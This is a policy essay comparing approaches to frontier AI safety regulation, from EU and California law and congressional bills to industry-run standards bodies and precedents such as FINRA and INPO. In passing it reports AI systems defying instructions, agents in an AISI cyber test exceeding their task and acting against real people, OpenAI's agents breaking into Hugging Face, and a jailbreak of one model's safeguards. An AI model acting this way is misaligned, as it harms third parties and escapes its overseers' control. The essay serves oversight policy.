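A national law has limited effect on a global race to develop AI. Koonin (2026), at the Hoover Institution, argues that regulating the use of AI at home is broadly feasible, but that governments would struggle to verify compliance with rules on developing frontier systems worldwide. Testing before release falls between the two. Sexton would apply it to any laboratory, domestic or foreign, that wants to release a frontier model in the United States. The government could enforce this against a company that sells access to its model, but would have much more trouble enforcing it against a foreign developer that puts a model online for anyone to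 download.

Other supporters care most about who makes the decisions. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, argues at Brookings that "Power does not regulate itself" and asks whether companies or democratic institutions will write AI's rules. Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, also wants workers and civil society to have a part. Steele (2026), writing for the Roosevelt Institute, the progressive think tank Wilkins heads, draws lessons about AI self-regulation from past financial crises. Steele accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory organisations inside a larger public system, but warns against locking in arrangements that benefit a few incumbents at the public's expense.

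Steele's argument is more about where the system should end up than about who should go first, so someone could agree with all of it and still let companies write the first draft. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) deals more directly with who should go first. At the G7 summit in June, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. The commentary recommends that governments accept the proposal on condition that they and civil society help draft the standards and that the standards are enforceable.

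Its precedents are the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, and the Basel III rules on bank capital. Both are good examples of enforceable standards, since countries that ignored the task force risked a financial blacklist and national regulators enforced Basel III. But public authorities wrote both sets of standards, so they provide little evidence of how well governments and companies would draft standards together.

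Government-run testing could also end up serving the industry's interests. Tech Policy Press objects to relying on the discretion of a few chief executives, but argues that a federal review directly influenced by technology companies would be no better. This is a fair warning about how to design a review, and it applies at least as much to standards that the companies write themselves.

### Microsoft's December proposal

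In July 2026 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Fortune (2026) that the government "doesn't have the tools it needs" but should avoid being heavy-handed. On 8 December Smith (2026) wrote in *AI safety can't wait* that AI systems had defied instructions during the year and that AI-enabled cyberattacks had taken down services. By then he thought voluntary disclosure requirements were not enough, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026).

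Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft says 'AI is slipping beyond our control', seeks a safety law* that Microsoft wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027 that would let the government halt the release of a frontier model it considers too dangerous. The government would test only models at the "true frontier", and cloud providers would have to know who is using AI models on their systems. Smith also wants to keep AI applications designed to break encryption entirely out of private hands, along with AI that builds ever more capable AI with unlimited computing power and no meaningful human oversight.

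Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), the white paper behind the proposal, divides the testing into layers. Companies test their own models, qualified outsiders assess them independently, and the government tests for the most consequential risks. Governments would set the safety standards and keep the final say over requirements and "consequential decisions". But they would build on practices already emerging in the industry and bring in its experts from the start, so even with this much government involvement, officials wouldn't have to invent the tests by themselves.

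Microsoft has commercial reasons to favor parts of its proposal. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, suspects the company of backing rules that would keep smaller rivals from catching up. The proposal partly addresses this concern by exempting open-weight models, which anyone can download, to spare smaller developers rules they couldn't meet. Its rules for cloud providers would also apply to Microsoft.

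But the exemption creates a gap, because testing before release matters more for models that people can download. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Microsoft's white paper suggests using the time between a breakthrough at the frontier and its wider spread to strengthen the systems that attackers might target. This works only if open models trail the ones the government has tested by long enough to fix the weaknesses.

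### The European Union's law and its Code of Practice

The European Union passed the AI Act before companies had agreed on standards. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the reporting threshold the United States set in 2023. Developers of these models have to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but the Act leaves most of the methods for doing so to later documents.

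One set of those documents came late. The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the technical standards for these rules by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules by up to 16 months, partly because companies still had no finished standards to follow. Slow government drafting can't be the whole explanation, because the committees writing the standards were full of industry experts. The legislators' mistake was to set a date for the legal duties on the assumption that the committees would be ready.

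For general-purpose models, the EU used a Code of Practice. Independent experts chaired the drafting, which started in autumn 2024 and involved about 1,000 participants, including model developers, academics and civil society groups. They published three drafts before the final text in July 2025, which was about ten weeks late but came out three weeks before the developers' duties began on 2 August.

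Companies can choose whether to sign the Code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Under a purely voluntary code, Meta would have had no further obligation. Because the Act is law, Meta must still comply with it and find another way to show that it does, while signatories can point to the Code.

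The companies also negotiated under a deadline. Their duties would begin in August 2025 whether or not they liked the text, and the Act allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if the Code failed. The drafters produced a text covering several kinds of severe risk in about nine months, while the Frontier Model Forum took 22 months to describe an emerging consensus on one biological threshold. The drafters had some advantage because they could borrow from frameworks that companies had already written. But the comparison suggests that a law can speed up agreement, a possibility that advocates of the companies-first position tend to overlook.

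The EU's law itself took effect in stages. For the first year, developers had legal duties, but the Commission couldn't punish them for neglecting those duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers have been in force for only four months, which is too short to tell whether they make models safer.

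### California's law on company frameworks

California tried a different way of legislating early. After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, the governor asked a group of experts for advice, and their report outlined a "trust but verify" approach. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, followed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Each company decides what its framework contains, but breaking a published framework violates state law and carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million. So the state could make companies' safety commitments enforceable without knowing which test or safeguard is best.

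This also limits the law, because the state can hold a company that writes a weak framework only to weak promises. A company may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why. The law's definition of catastrophe covers more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, but companies only have to report how they reduce such risks and need not halt a deployment, as Just Security points out. SB 53 therefore falls well short of mandatory government testing.

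*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, examined how SB 53 was being implemented a year after it passed. They write that policymakers face a dilemma because acting early may entrench an ineffective rule, while acting late may leave the public exposed. They think SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence that later rules can use. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

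Their report is more critical of the "verify" half. California still needs more capacity to evaluate models and assess companies' claims, and it must ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents. It also has to decide how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials should sort through incident reports. These gaps matter because, without people who can check a framework, California would mostly be trusting developers. Early government testing could help fill such gaps.

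### The proposals before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had passed. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would leave stronger state laws in place.

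| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Contains no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable when models harm third parties in unintended ways, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

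The MONITOR Act comes closest to the strong claim, because it would require a government decision before every covered release. The FRONTIER Act began with a lighter design. In the July version, which Trahan introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte, the government would license private auditors called independent verification organisations. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development.

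Sexton sees two problems with that design. AI companies would pay the auditors who judge them, which could lead the auditors to approve them without real scrutiny. And nobody, public or private, would have to decide before release whether the model should reach the public. A power to intervene after an alarm is useful, but only if someone raises the alarm in time.

Representative Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, is preparing another bill with a "kill switch", according to a notice beside the Associated Press article *Microsoft President Joins Industry Calls for AI Safety Guardrails* (2026). Even if Congress met Microsoft's target and passed the SAFE AI Act in mid-2027, most of its measures would start 18 months later, around the end of 2028.

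### Whether governments have the skill and speed

Several supporters of public oversight concede much of the main objection to it. In *Governing the AI Transition*, Wheeler (2026) calls legislating during a technological change important but risky, because lawmakers "define tomorrow in terms of what is known today". Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, wants closer scrutiny of the most capable models but writes that existing government systems are not suited to detecting their risks or judging developers' safeguards, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

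The objection was valid for the first draft of the EU's AI Act, which legislators had to rework after ChatGPT came out. It was also valid for the American export controls of June 2026. According to Sexton, another company found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government then issued the order without systematically comparing Fable 5 with other models, although OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities. Government testers had already got past most of the safeguards on an Anthropic model in 2024, so a single successful jailbreak was a poor reason to treat one model as uniquely dangerous.

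Officials made that decision quickly, but they lacked a procedure and, apparently, the advice of people who had tested the model. The episode is an argument for involving government testers earlier, since officials who already had test results for several models could have put the report in context, though people who want companies to go first can also cite it as a warning about government command.

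Mandatory review could still be slow. Sexton, who supports it, notes that developers release frontier models every few months while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. A review with no time limit could, for instance, delay a model that defenders need to find flaws in their own software. Sexton would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first and put time limits on decisions to block a model.

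The companies' expertise is also less complete than the objection implies. No institution, "public or private, has done frontier evaluation at scale", according to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations. Developers know their own models best, but none has had to compare every leading model by the same method, and they may not be trying to learn how while governments wait for them.

Legislators in the EU and California avoided much of this problem by leaving the methods to others. They required developers to manage severe risks by a set date. Independent experts then wrote the methods in the EU's Code with help from companies, and in California each company wrote its own under SB 53. Neither the Code nor SB 53 sets a common score at which every developer must hold back a model. Governments were least able to write that part in 2025, and companies hadn't agreed on such a score either.

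A law that requires developers to submit their models for testing needs a definition of which models it covers, a secure place to run the tests and staff who can do the work. A law that lets officials block a release also needs a threshold for when a result is bad enough. Without an agreed threshold, officials would have to use their own judgement, and Gadinis's worry about a president who favours some companies becomes serious. Congress could start by requiring testing and the publication of as much of the results as security allows, then add a general power to block releases once the testers can defend a threshold. A test might reveal an urgent danger before then, so the first law would probably need a narrow emergency power to block releases, with a short time limit and court review.

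## The case for building standards jointly and in stages

Congress could also begin with tests that companies agree to and pay for, then make them compulsory once they work, which is roughly what supporters of the joint and staged approach want. Governments have legal authority and classified knowledge, but often can't afford to hire the people who understand frontier models best. Companies have those people and the computers, but can't make one another follow a standard. A joint body could start before the science is settled, and a bad test would do less harm while it is voluntary.

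The difficult part is moving from voluntary to compulsory standards. Supporters have described the body they want in some detail but have said much less about how and when this change should happen.

### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published his version on 14 July 2026. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes that the United States set up a standards body under federal oversight. It would work roughly as follows:

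1. The industry pays most of the cost. Hassabis expects the body to need a lot of money, both to attract leading experts and to run large tests.
2. The body picks a set of benchmarks and sets thresholds on them. A model that reaches the thresholds counts as "Frontier-class", whatever country it comes from and whether or not anyone can download it. Other models are exempt.
3. Developers of frontier models voluntarily share them with the body up to 30 days before release. The body tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories help with the tests that bear on national security.
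4. The body updates the tests, perhaps every three months at first. It consults the companies on them in the beginning, but later writes its own and keeps them private so that developers can't train their models on them.
5. Once the process has proved "effective and robust", a frontier model has to pass it before its developer can deploy it in the United States.

Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. He told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that independent members should hold a majority on its board and that he hoped it would be running before the end of the year. It seems not to have started by early December. The Treasury's similar plan had stalled, and SAFA, the body three companies were planning, would have no federal supervisor.

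The fifth step needs a pass mark, which the first four don't. A model that is very good at finding software flaws doesn't necessarily fail, since defenders want such a model too. Passing would presumably depend on whether its safeguards keep that ability away from attackers, but Hassabis doesn't explain this. The companies and the government could spend years improving their measurements and still reach the compulsory stage without agreeing on the pass mark.

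Hassabis also gave Axios a reason to hurry. Within 18 months, he said, today's cyber capabilities, along with much graver biological and nuclear threats, could exist in open models that no government controls. If he is right, a voluntary stage lasting much beyond the start of 2028 would be too long.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants binding regulation from an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. Axios describes him and Hassabis as differing mainly on who should hold the authority. They may also differ on timing, since Hassabis would make compliance mandatory only after the body has proved itself.

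### How FINRA works

FINRA, the body Hassabis wants to imitate, has much more legal backing than the phrase "self-regulatory organisation" suggests. Groups of American traders have written rules for themselves since the 1790s, according to FINRA's *Our History*. After the 1929 crash, Congress created the SEC and required the stock exchanges to register with it, but let them keep policing their own members.

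The Maloney Act of 1938 extended this arrangement to dealers who traded outside the exchanges. Their associations could register with the SEC and do most of the regulating, while the SEC supervised them and kept the power to regulate dealers directly. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939 and began to censure, fine and expel members. FINRA succeeded it in 2007.

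Congress had a practical reason for sharing the work. It believed at the time that direct regulation would require a much larger SEC and a lot more public money, as quoted in Cook (2017), *Testimony Before the Subcommittee on Capital Markets, Securities, and Investment*. That argument applies well to frontier AI, where government salaries are far below what companies pay.

But Congress itself set the purpose of the dealers' rules. According to the Mercatus Center, an association could register only if it had rules that, among other things, prevented fraud, protected investors, disciplined members and represented them fairly. An equivalent law for AI would have to state which harms the standards should prevent before the companies wrote the detail.

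Every firm and broker that sells securities to the US public must now register with FINRA. This requirement was the last part of the system to arrive. Until 1983, a dealer could stay out of FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, and answer directly to the SEC. FINRA is therefore a fair precedent for building standards in stages, but the move to compulsory membership took more than four decades.

According to Cook, FINRA's chief executive, the SEC approves or rejects FINRA's rules after asking for public comment, and can add or delete rules itself. It also inspects FINRA's work and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished, which can then appeal to the federal courts. In 2017 about 45 SEC staff worked mainly on overseeing FINRA. FINRA carried out more than 4,100 examinations in 2016 and brought more than 1,400 disciplinary actions.

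| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's standards body |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Mostly fees from the firms it regulates | Mostly industry |
| Board | 11 public seats, 10 industry seats and the chief executive | Independent majority, with industry, government and open-source members |
| Who must take part | Every firm that sells securities to the public | Nobody at first, then every developer that wants to deploy a frontier model in the US |
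| Approval of rules | SEC, after public comment | "Federally overseen", with no procedure given |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | No access to the US market in the compulsory stage; no fines mentioned |
| Appeals | SEC, then federal courts | Not mentioned |

Hassabis copies FINRA's funding and the balance of its board, but leaves out most of the mechanisms that let a public authority correct FINRA's mistakes. A statute could add them. Without one, a small developer that thought its larger rivals had written an unfair test would have nowhere to appeal.

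Even supervised self-regulation has failed. In the 1990s academics noticed that dealers were avoiding price quotes in odd eighths of a dollar, which widened the gap between buying and selling prices and raised their profits. The *FINRA Governance Review* by PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, says the NASD had known the facts for a substantial time and done nothing. The NASD then agreed to give people from outside the industry a majority on its board.

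So the NASD got its independent majority only after a scandal, more than half a century after it started. The academics also had price quotes to work from. Outsiders have no comparable data on how often an AI company's safeguards fail, so an AI standards body could protect its members' interests for longer before anyone noticed. That is a good reason to give the body an independent majority from the first day and to have it publish more than the NASD did.

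A majority of public seats isn't complete protection, either. FINRA's board appoints its own public governors from candidates its nominating committee proposes. They can't have a material business relationship with a broker, but FINRA lists a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler among the current 11. Someone with that background brings useful knowledge but may also see problems much as the industry does.

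In *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*, Gruver (2026), a retired Goldman Sachs partner, wants Congress to copy the 1930s model for AI, with strong legal limits to stop the proposed body, SAFA, from becoming a cartel. Gruver expects customers to shun AI developed outside SAFA, just as no investor would use a broker outside FINRA. But a broker outside FINRA can't lawfully sell to the public, so investors seldom have the choice. Customers could still choose an AI company outside SAFA, and many might not care whether it was a member.

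FINRA's position is also less secure than the AI proposals tend to assume. At congressional hearings in March 2026, some lawmakers questioned whether it should exist, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA remains under pressure* (2026). They complained that it has powers like a government agency's but not the same transparency duties. A court has also ruled that FINRA must go to the SEC before it expels a firm. The Heritage Foundation's *Reforming FINRA* argues that FINRA is no longer a true self-regulator, citing the public majority on its board. An AI body with real independence and penalties would probably face the same complaints.

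### Keeping company money away from the standards

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) accept the general idea of a FINRA for AI but object to how it would be funded. Nguyen was formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi NIST's chief AI adviser. Their proposal, written for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), splits the work into specifications, infrastructure and evaluation, with separate institutions and funding for each.

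For a hacking test, the specification states what counts as a success and how many successes are too many. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the specification, because it determines what "safe" means. The infrastructure is the software and equipment that run the test. Companies would pay for it, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds benchmarks, so that results from different testers could be compared.

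Evaluation means running the test and judging the results. Nguyen and colleagues would give this work to institutions with a record of serving the public interest. They suggest combining an organisation such as RAND, which can handle classified research, with one such as the Center for Democracy & Technology, which knows about civil rights. Together they would coordinate the evaluators who already work in governments, nonprofits and universities.

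Company-paid evaluation has been compared to credit ratings. A company that wants to sell a bond usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay. The agency depends on fees from the companies it rates, and a company that expects a poor rating can try another agency. Before the financial crisis of 2008, agencies gave their highest ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. An AI evaluator that depends on developers' fees has a similar reason to be lenient.

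The comparison fits the September accord closely, because each company picks and pays its own auditor. It fits FINRA less well, since a broker can't choose a more lenient regulator or stop paying fees without leaving the market. In the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, however, a company could withdraw both its model and its funding. The body would therefore depend most on the companies while it was writing the tests that would later bind them.

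As a partial answer, Nguyen and colleagues propose tying funding to access in agreements that last several years. These would also cover models that companies use internally and haven't released. A company that disliked a result couldn't quietly stop paying or sharing its models before the agreement ran out.

They also try to help officials who know that a test is wrong but can't say why. A small group with security clearance would use government intelligence to improve the tests, but would not write them. Findings would be divided into three levels: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of what the model can do. They want these levels fixed before the first sensitive result, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has defined the limits.

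The design has gaps too, including where the "neutral" money for the specifications would come from. The obvious sources are the government and philanthropists. CAISI's budget was $15 million in July 2026, which doesn't suggest that the government was eager to pay. Philanthropists might be, but some of them made their money in AI, so their funding might not be neutral.

Nguyen and colleagues also implicitly disagree with Hassabis about what the last stage should require. Hassabis wants each frontier model to pass a test. They advise against certifying a model's score at one moment, since models change so quickly, and would instead certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring. A government could probably make process certification binding sooner, because it doesn't require a stable score. But outside certification had no clear effect in the chemical industry, so a certificate for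 processes alone might not mean much.

Nguyen returned to the subject after the accord in CFR's *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026). He expects the White House task force to let the six signatories set up a self-regulatory organisation. He points out that FINRA owes its legitimacy partly to its thousands of members. He would add government laboratories, public-interest groups and AI users in finance and health care to the six companies. If the companies ignored their advice, these participants could say so publicly or go to a government overseer.

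The number of members also affects how easily a body can discipline them. FINRA oversaw 3,249 firms at the end of 2024, so it could expel one without much effect on its budget. A body with six members that expelled one could lose a large share of its income and its only way to examine that company's models, so it would need government backing more than FINRA does.

### Nuclear power and aviation

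Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw lessons from two industries where failures kill people. They judge from regulatory documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories that industry consortia have been key to improving safety in both. They conclude that voluntary initiatives can be important in frontier AI, and address two of their seven recommendations to national regulators.

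Simpson and colleagues chose industries where consortia did well, so their study can't show how often such initiatives fail. The chemical industry's early code, which had no penalties, did poorly, so it is worth asking what nuclear operators and airlines had that chemical firms lacked.

After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the recommendation of a panel appointed by President Carter, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO inspects plants and shares the lessons from one plant's problems with the others.

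Operators cooperated in large part because they feared a shared disaster. INPO's founders assumed that one accident could ruin every nuclear company, according to E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. The assumption was reasonable. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan led Germany to phase out nuclear power.

Operators also had a financial stake in one another's safety. Reddy, writing about insurance for AI, explains that the Price-Anderson Act made each operator buy as much private insurance as it could get and pay an extra premium towards the damage after a major accident anywhere in the country. A careless operator could cost a careful one money, so each had a reason to watch the others. But Congress added the shared payments in 1975, and the industry founded INPO only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so this incentive was probably too weak by itself.

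The government contributed the power to close a plant. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's inspections had already found the problem with the plant's management, but years of criticism from INPO had not brought enough change.

Frontier AI has little of this. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, customers worried about OpenAI could switch to Anthropic or Google, so one company's accident might help its rivals. A large enough disaster could still turn the public against all of them, and a company that believed this would have a reason to police the others. Congress could strengthen that reason by making frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe, as nuclear operators do. Neither Hassabis nor Nguyen and colleagues propose this cost sharing.

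In aviation, government has contributed in a different way, by collecting reports of hazards. According to Econlib, the crash of TWA Flight 514 in December 1974 drew attention to the need to collect safety information, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System followed. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others report hazards to it voluntarily and in confidence. The system has received more than 1.8 million reports, according to its director in ACSF's *Assessing the Health of Aviation Safety Reporting in Bizav*.

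NASA runs the system, so people send their reports to an agency that doesn't regulate them. The FAA's *Voluntary Safety Programs* describes a related programme for employees of airlines and repair stations, in which the FAA, the company and usually a union resolve problems through correction instead of punishment. An industry association could collect reports too, but only the FAA could promise leniency to the people who sent them, and that promise mattered because the FAA could otherwise punish them.

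An engineer who sees an AI agent escape from a test environment may keep quiet if reporting it could lead to a fine or a lawsuit. A government could offer protection in exchange for prompt reports of such incidents. The protection would need limits so that a company couldn't use a report to excuse recklessness.

The FAA also works directly with the industry on safety priorities. In 1998 it formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team with NASA and the industry because all three were already using accident data to look for the biggest risks, according to Senate testimony published by InsuranceNewsNet.

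But the order of events in these industries fits poorly with the joint and staged position. Business of Government describes the FAA as moving from command-and-control towards voluntary partnerships, the reverse of Hassabis's sequence. The FAA already licensed airlines and pilots when it began to forgive honest mistakes. The federal government licensed nuclear reactors long before INPO existed. When a presidential commission considered a version of INPO for offshore drilling in 2010, its co-chair said it would add to strong federal regulation.

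Nuclear power and aviation are therefore good evidence for having companies and governments work together, but weak evidence for delaying binding rules. The securities industry is the better precedent for delay, since its members had rules of their own for well over a century before the crash of 1929 led Congress to put them under federal supervision.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain has had something close to the voluntary stage for three years. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models before release with the developers' consent. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that this testing has found dozens of vulnerabilities. Several other countries' institutes use AISI's free testing software, Inspect, so AISI has influenced how people test models without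 imposing requirements on anyone.

In October 2026 AISI went further and set out which technical practices developers most urgently need. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that dangers now appear while a model is still in development. AISI wants to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards. It says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and describes its role as contributing expertise to an industry-wide effort.

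AISI also works with similar bodies abroad through a ten-member network that includes the United States and the European Union. The network finished its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). So public testers can help write standards before companies agree, without requiring anyone to follow them.

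Public testers make mistakes as well. In August AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone well beyond their task and acted against real people. It had given them internet access to imitate the tools of a real attacker. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes. By 1 October it could resume most of the work. OpenAI and Anthropic also reported incidents of their own over the summer, so any standard for testing agents has to deal with this problem, and AISI now has direct experience of it. But the case for compulsory government testing is weaker if the government can't run the tests safely.

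The larger weakness is that testers can't always get access to models. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* in 2024 that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release, although the companies had agreed to this at a summit in Britain the previous November. In September 2026, AISI lost access through no choice of the developers, when the White House reportedly asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from it until US agencies had finished their reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI got its access back after 17 days. Under Hassabis's plan, testers would have 30 days with a model, so a delay that long would leave them 13.

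After the Hugging Face incident, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

Another Commons committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, reported on 18 November. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI's work but finds that Britain has no legal framework for frontier AI safety. AISI "is not a regulator", and voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that it will see new models before release or learn about incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee lists ten gaps, including no statutory powers to get access to models and no powers to restrict or halt deployment.

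Parliament could make the first stage binding by granting AISI a right of access now, then add a power to halt deployment later.

A right of access would help most against a developer that refuses access. It would help less against a request from the US government, because an American company would then face conflicting demands from two governments and might delay its British launch. The committee notes that most of the advanced models come from firms based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Britain can set conditions for selling a model to British customers, but it can't make a company sell to them.

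Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should rely less on early access. AISI could help set requirements for British firms that check AI systems, and the national accreditation service could certify the firms that meet them. This would spread AISI's expertise and make it less dependent on a few companies. But those firms would also need access to the models and would have even less power than AISI to demand it.

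### What would trigger the next stage

Hassabis would make the process compulsory once it has become "effective and robust". This is sensible in principle, since nobody should have to pass a test that doesn't work. But he doesn't say how success would be measured or who would judge it.

The companies and the government could agree on a measure in advance. For example, two independent teams might have to get scores within five percentage points of each other on the same model. Testers might also have to identify nine out of ten models whose safeguards someone had secretly weakened. The British cyber tests of 2024 would probably have failed the first condition, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score changed so much between two exercises. Setting the numbers before anyone knows which companies they will inconvenience matters more than the exact values.

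It also matters who decides that the tests have met the conditions. A body that depends on company money has a reason to keep finding that its tests aren't ready. A government agency, on the other hand, might declare weak tests ready because a minister or president wants to look tough. FINRA's arrangement suggests a compromise in which the standards body proposes the change and a public supervisor accepts or rejects it after hearing from outsiders.

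Another problem with a trigger that depends only on the quality of the tests is that models keep improving while the tests are being developed. Since late 2024, the cyber tasks that frontier models can reliably finish have become twice as long every five months, according to AISI figures in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). At that rate, the tasks would become about 28 times as long during a two-year voluntary stage. Testers might spend those two years perfecting a test for models that are no longer a concern.

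A government could therefore also require testing once a model shows a dangerous capability. If any model gave substantial help with a biological weapon, for example, developers of similar models would have to submit them for testing, even if the test methods were still rough. The disadvantage is that officials would be using compulsory powers when they least trusted their measurements, so the rule should probably expire after a few months unless the legislature renewed it.

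Given the European Union's trouble with its high-risk rules, it would be safer to set a date for deciding whether to impose duties than a date for the duties to begin, although a fixed start date is simpler and lets companies plan. For instance, a year after the voluntary tests began, the supervisor would have to publish whether they had met the agreed conditions. If they hadn't, it would have to say which ones they had missed and set a new date.

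If nobody sets a trigger in advance, the most likely one is an accident. Federal supervision of stock exchanges followed the 1929 crash, INPO followed Three Mile Island, and aviation's reporting system followed the loss of Flight 514. After a disaster, legislators act in a hurry and tend to write rules aimed at the one that just happened. With frontier AI, the first disaster could also be much worse than Three Mile Island, which killed nobody directly.

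An open-ended voluntary stage suits nearly everyone who could end it, because companies keep control of what they share and ministers avoid a quarrel with them. Britain's institute had trouble getting access to models in 2024 and again in 2026, and it still has no right to that access. The law that sets up a joint body should therefore specify what happens if the supervisor misses its deadline for deciding. Otherwise the supervisor could keep the whole system voluntary by failing to decide.

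## Does the order change what the standards say?

If a voluntary stage has no fixed end, the first draft of a standard may stay in use for years, so it matters who wrote it. The first drafter, whether a company or a government, can choose which harms count and how to measure them. It may also settle for what the least willing member accepts, or build tools that make later changes expensive.

The existing texts suggest that the order may affect which harms are listed and how much information companies share. It seems to matter less for the hardest part, a common score at which every developer must hold back a model, because neither companies nor governments have published one.

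### Choosing which harms count

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards on risk management, such as ISO 31000. The standards describe how to look for risks rather than listing them. This includes considering where a risk might come from, whom it could affect and how reliable the information is. The companies mostly start from a list of catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and test for those.

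A list is quicker to use, and these dangers are serious, but a company also decides what goes on it. OpenAI considers a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either instantaneous or irremediable. Meta's criteria are similar but leave out measurability. Suppose a model makes fraud 10 per cent cheaper for thousands of criminals. The losses could run to billions of dollars, but fraud isn't new and the harm builds gradually, so this risk would probably fail both companies' criteria.

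OpenAI also looks at "marginal risk", the risk a model adds compared with a baseline. If the baseline includes rivals' released models, each company can release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, and that model then becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards make developers state which baseline they use.

A consumer protection agency would probably have put fraud near the top of its list. But public drafters leave out risks too. The June 2026 order put security agencies in charge and covers only cyber capabilities, although federal testers had been examining biological risks since 2024. So the drafter's area of responsibility matters, as well as whether the drafter is public or private.

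### Choosing the measure

Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, mainly about how to make language models fairer. One of their examples is an international technical report on bias, ISO/IEC TR 24027, which doesn't directly address fairness. It treats bias as a special kind of accuracy problem, which makes bias easier to test for. But a model could score well by accurately predicting whom a prejudiced employer would hire, and so repeat the prejudice.

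Some of the experts thought standards bodies should keep to technical guidance of this kind and leave the ethics to others. That is reasonable as long as someone takes up the ethics. Otherwise a company can meet the standard and claim to have dealt with bias.

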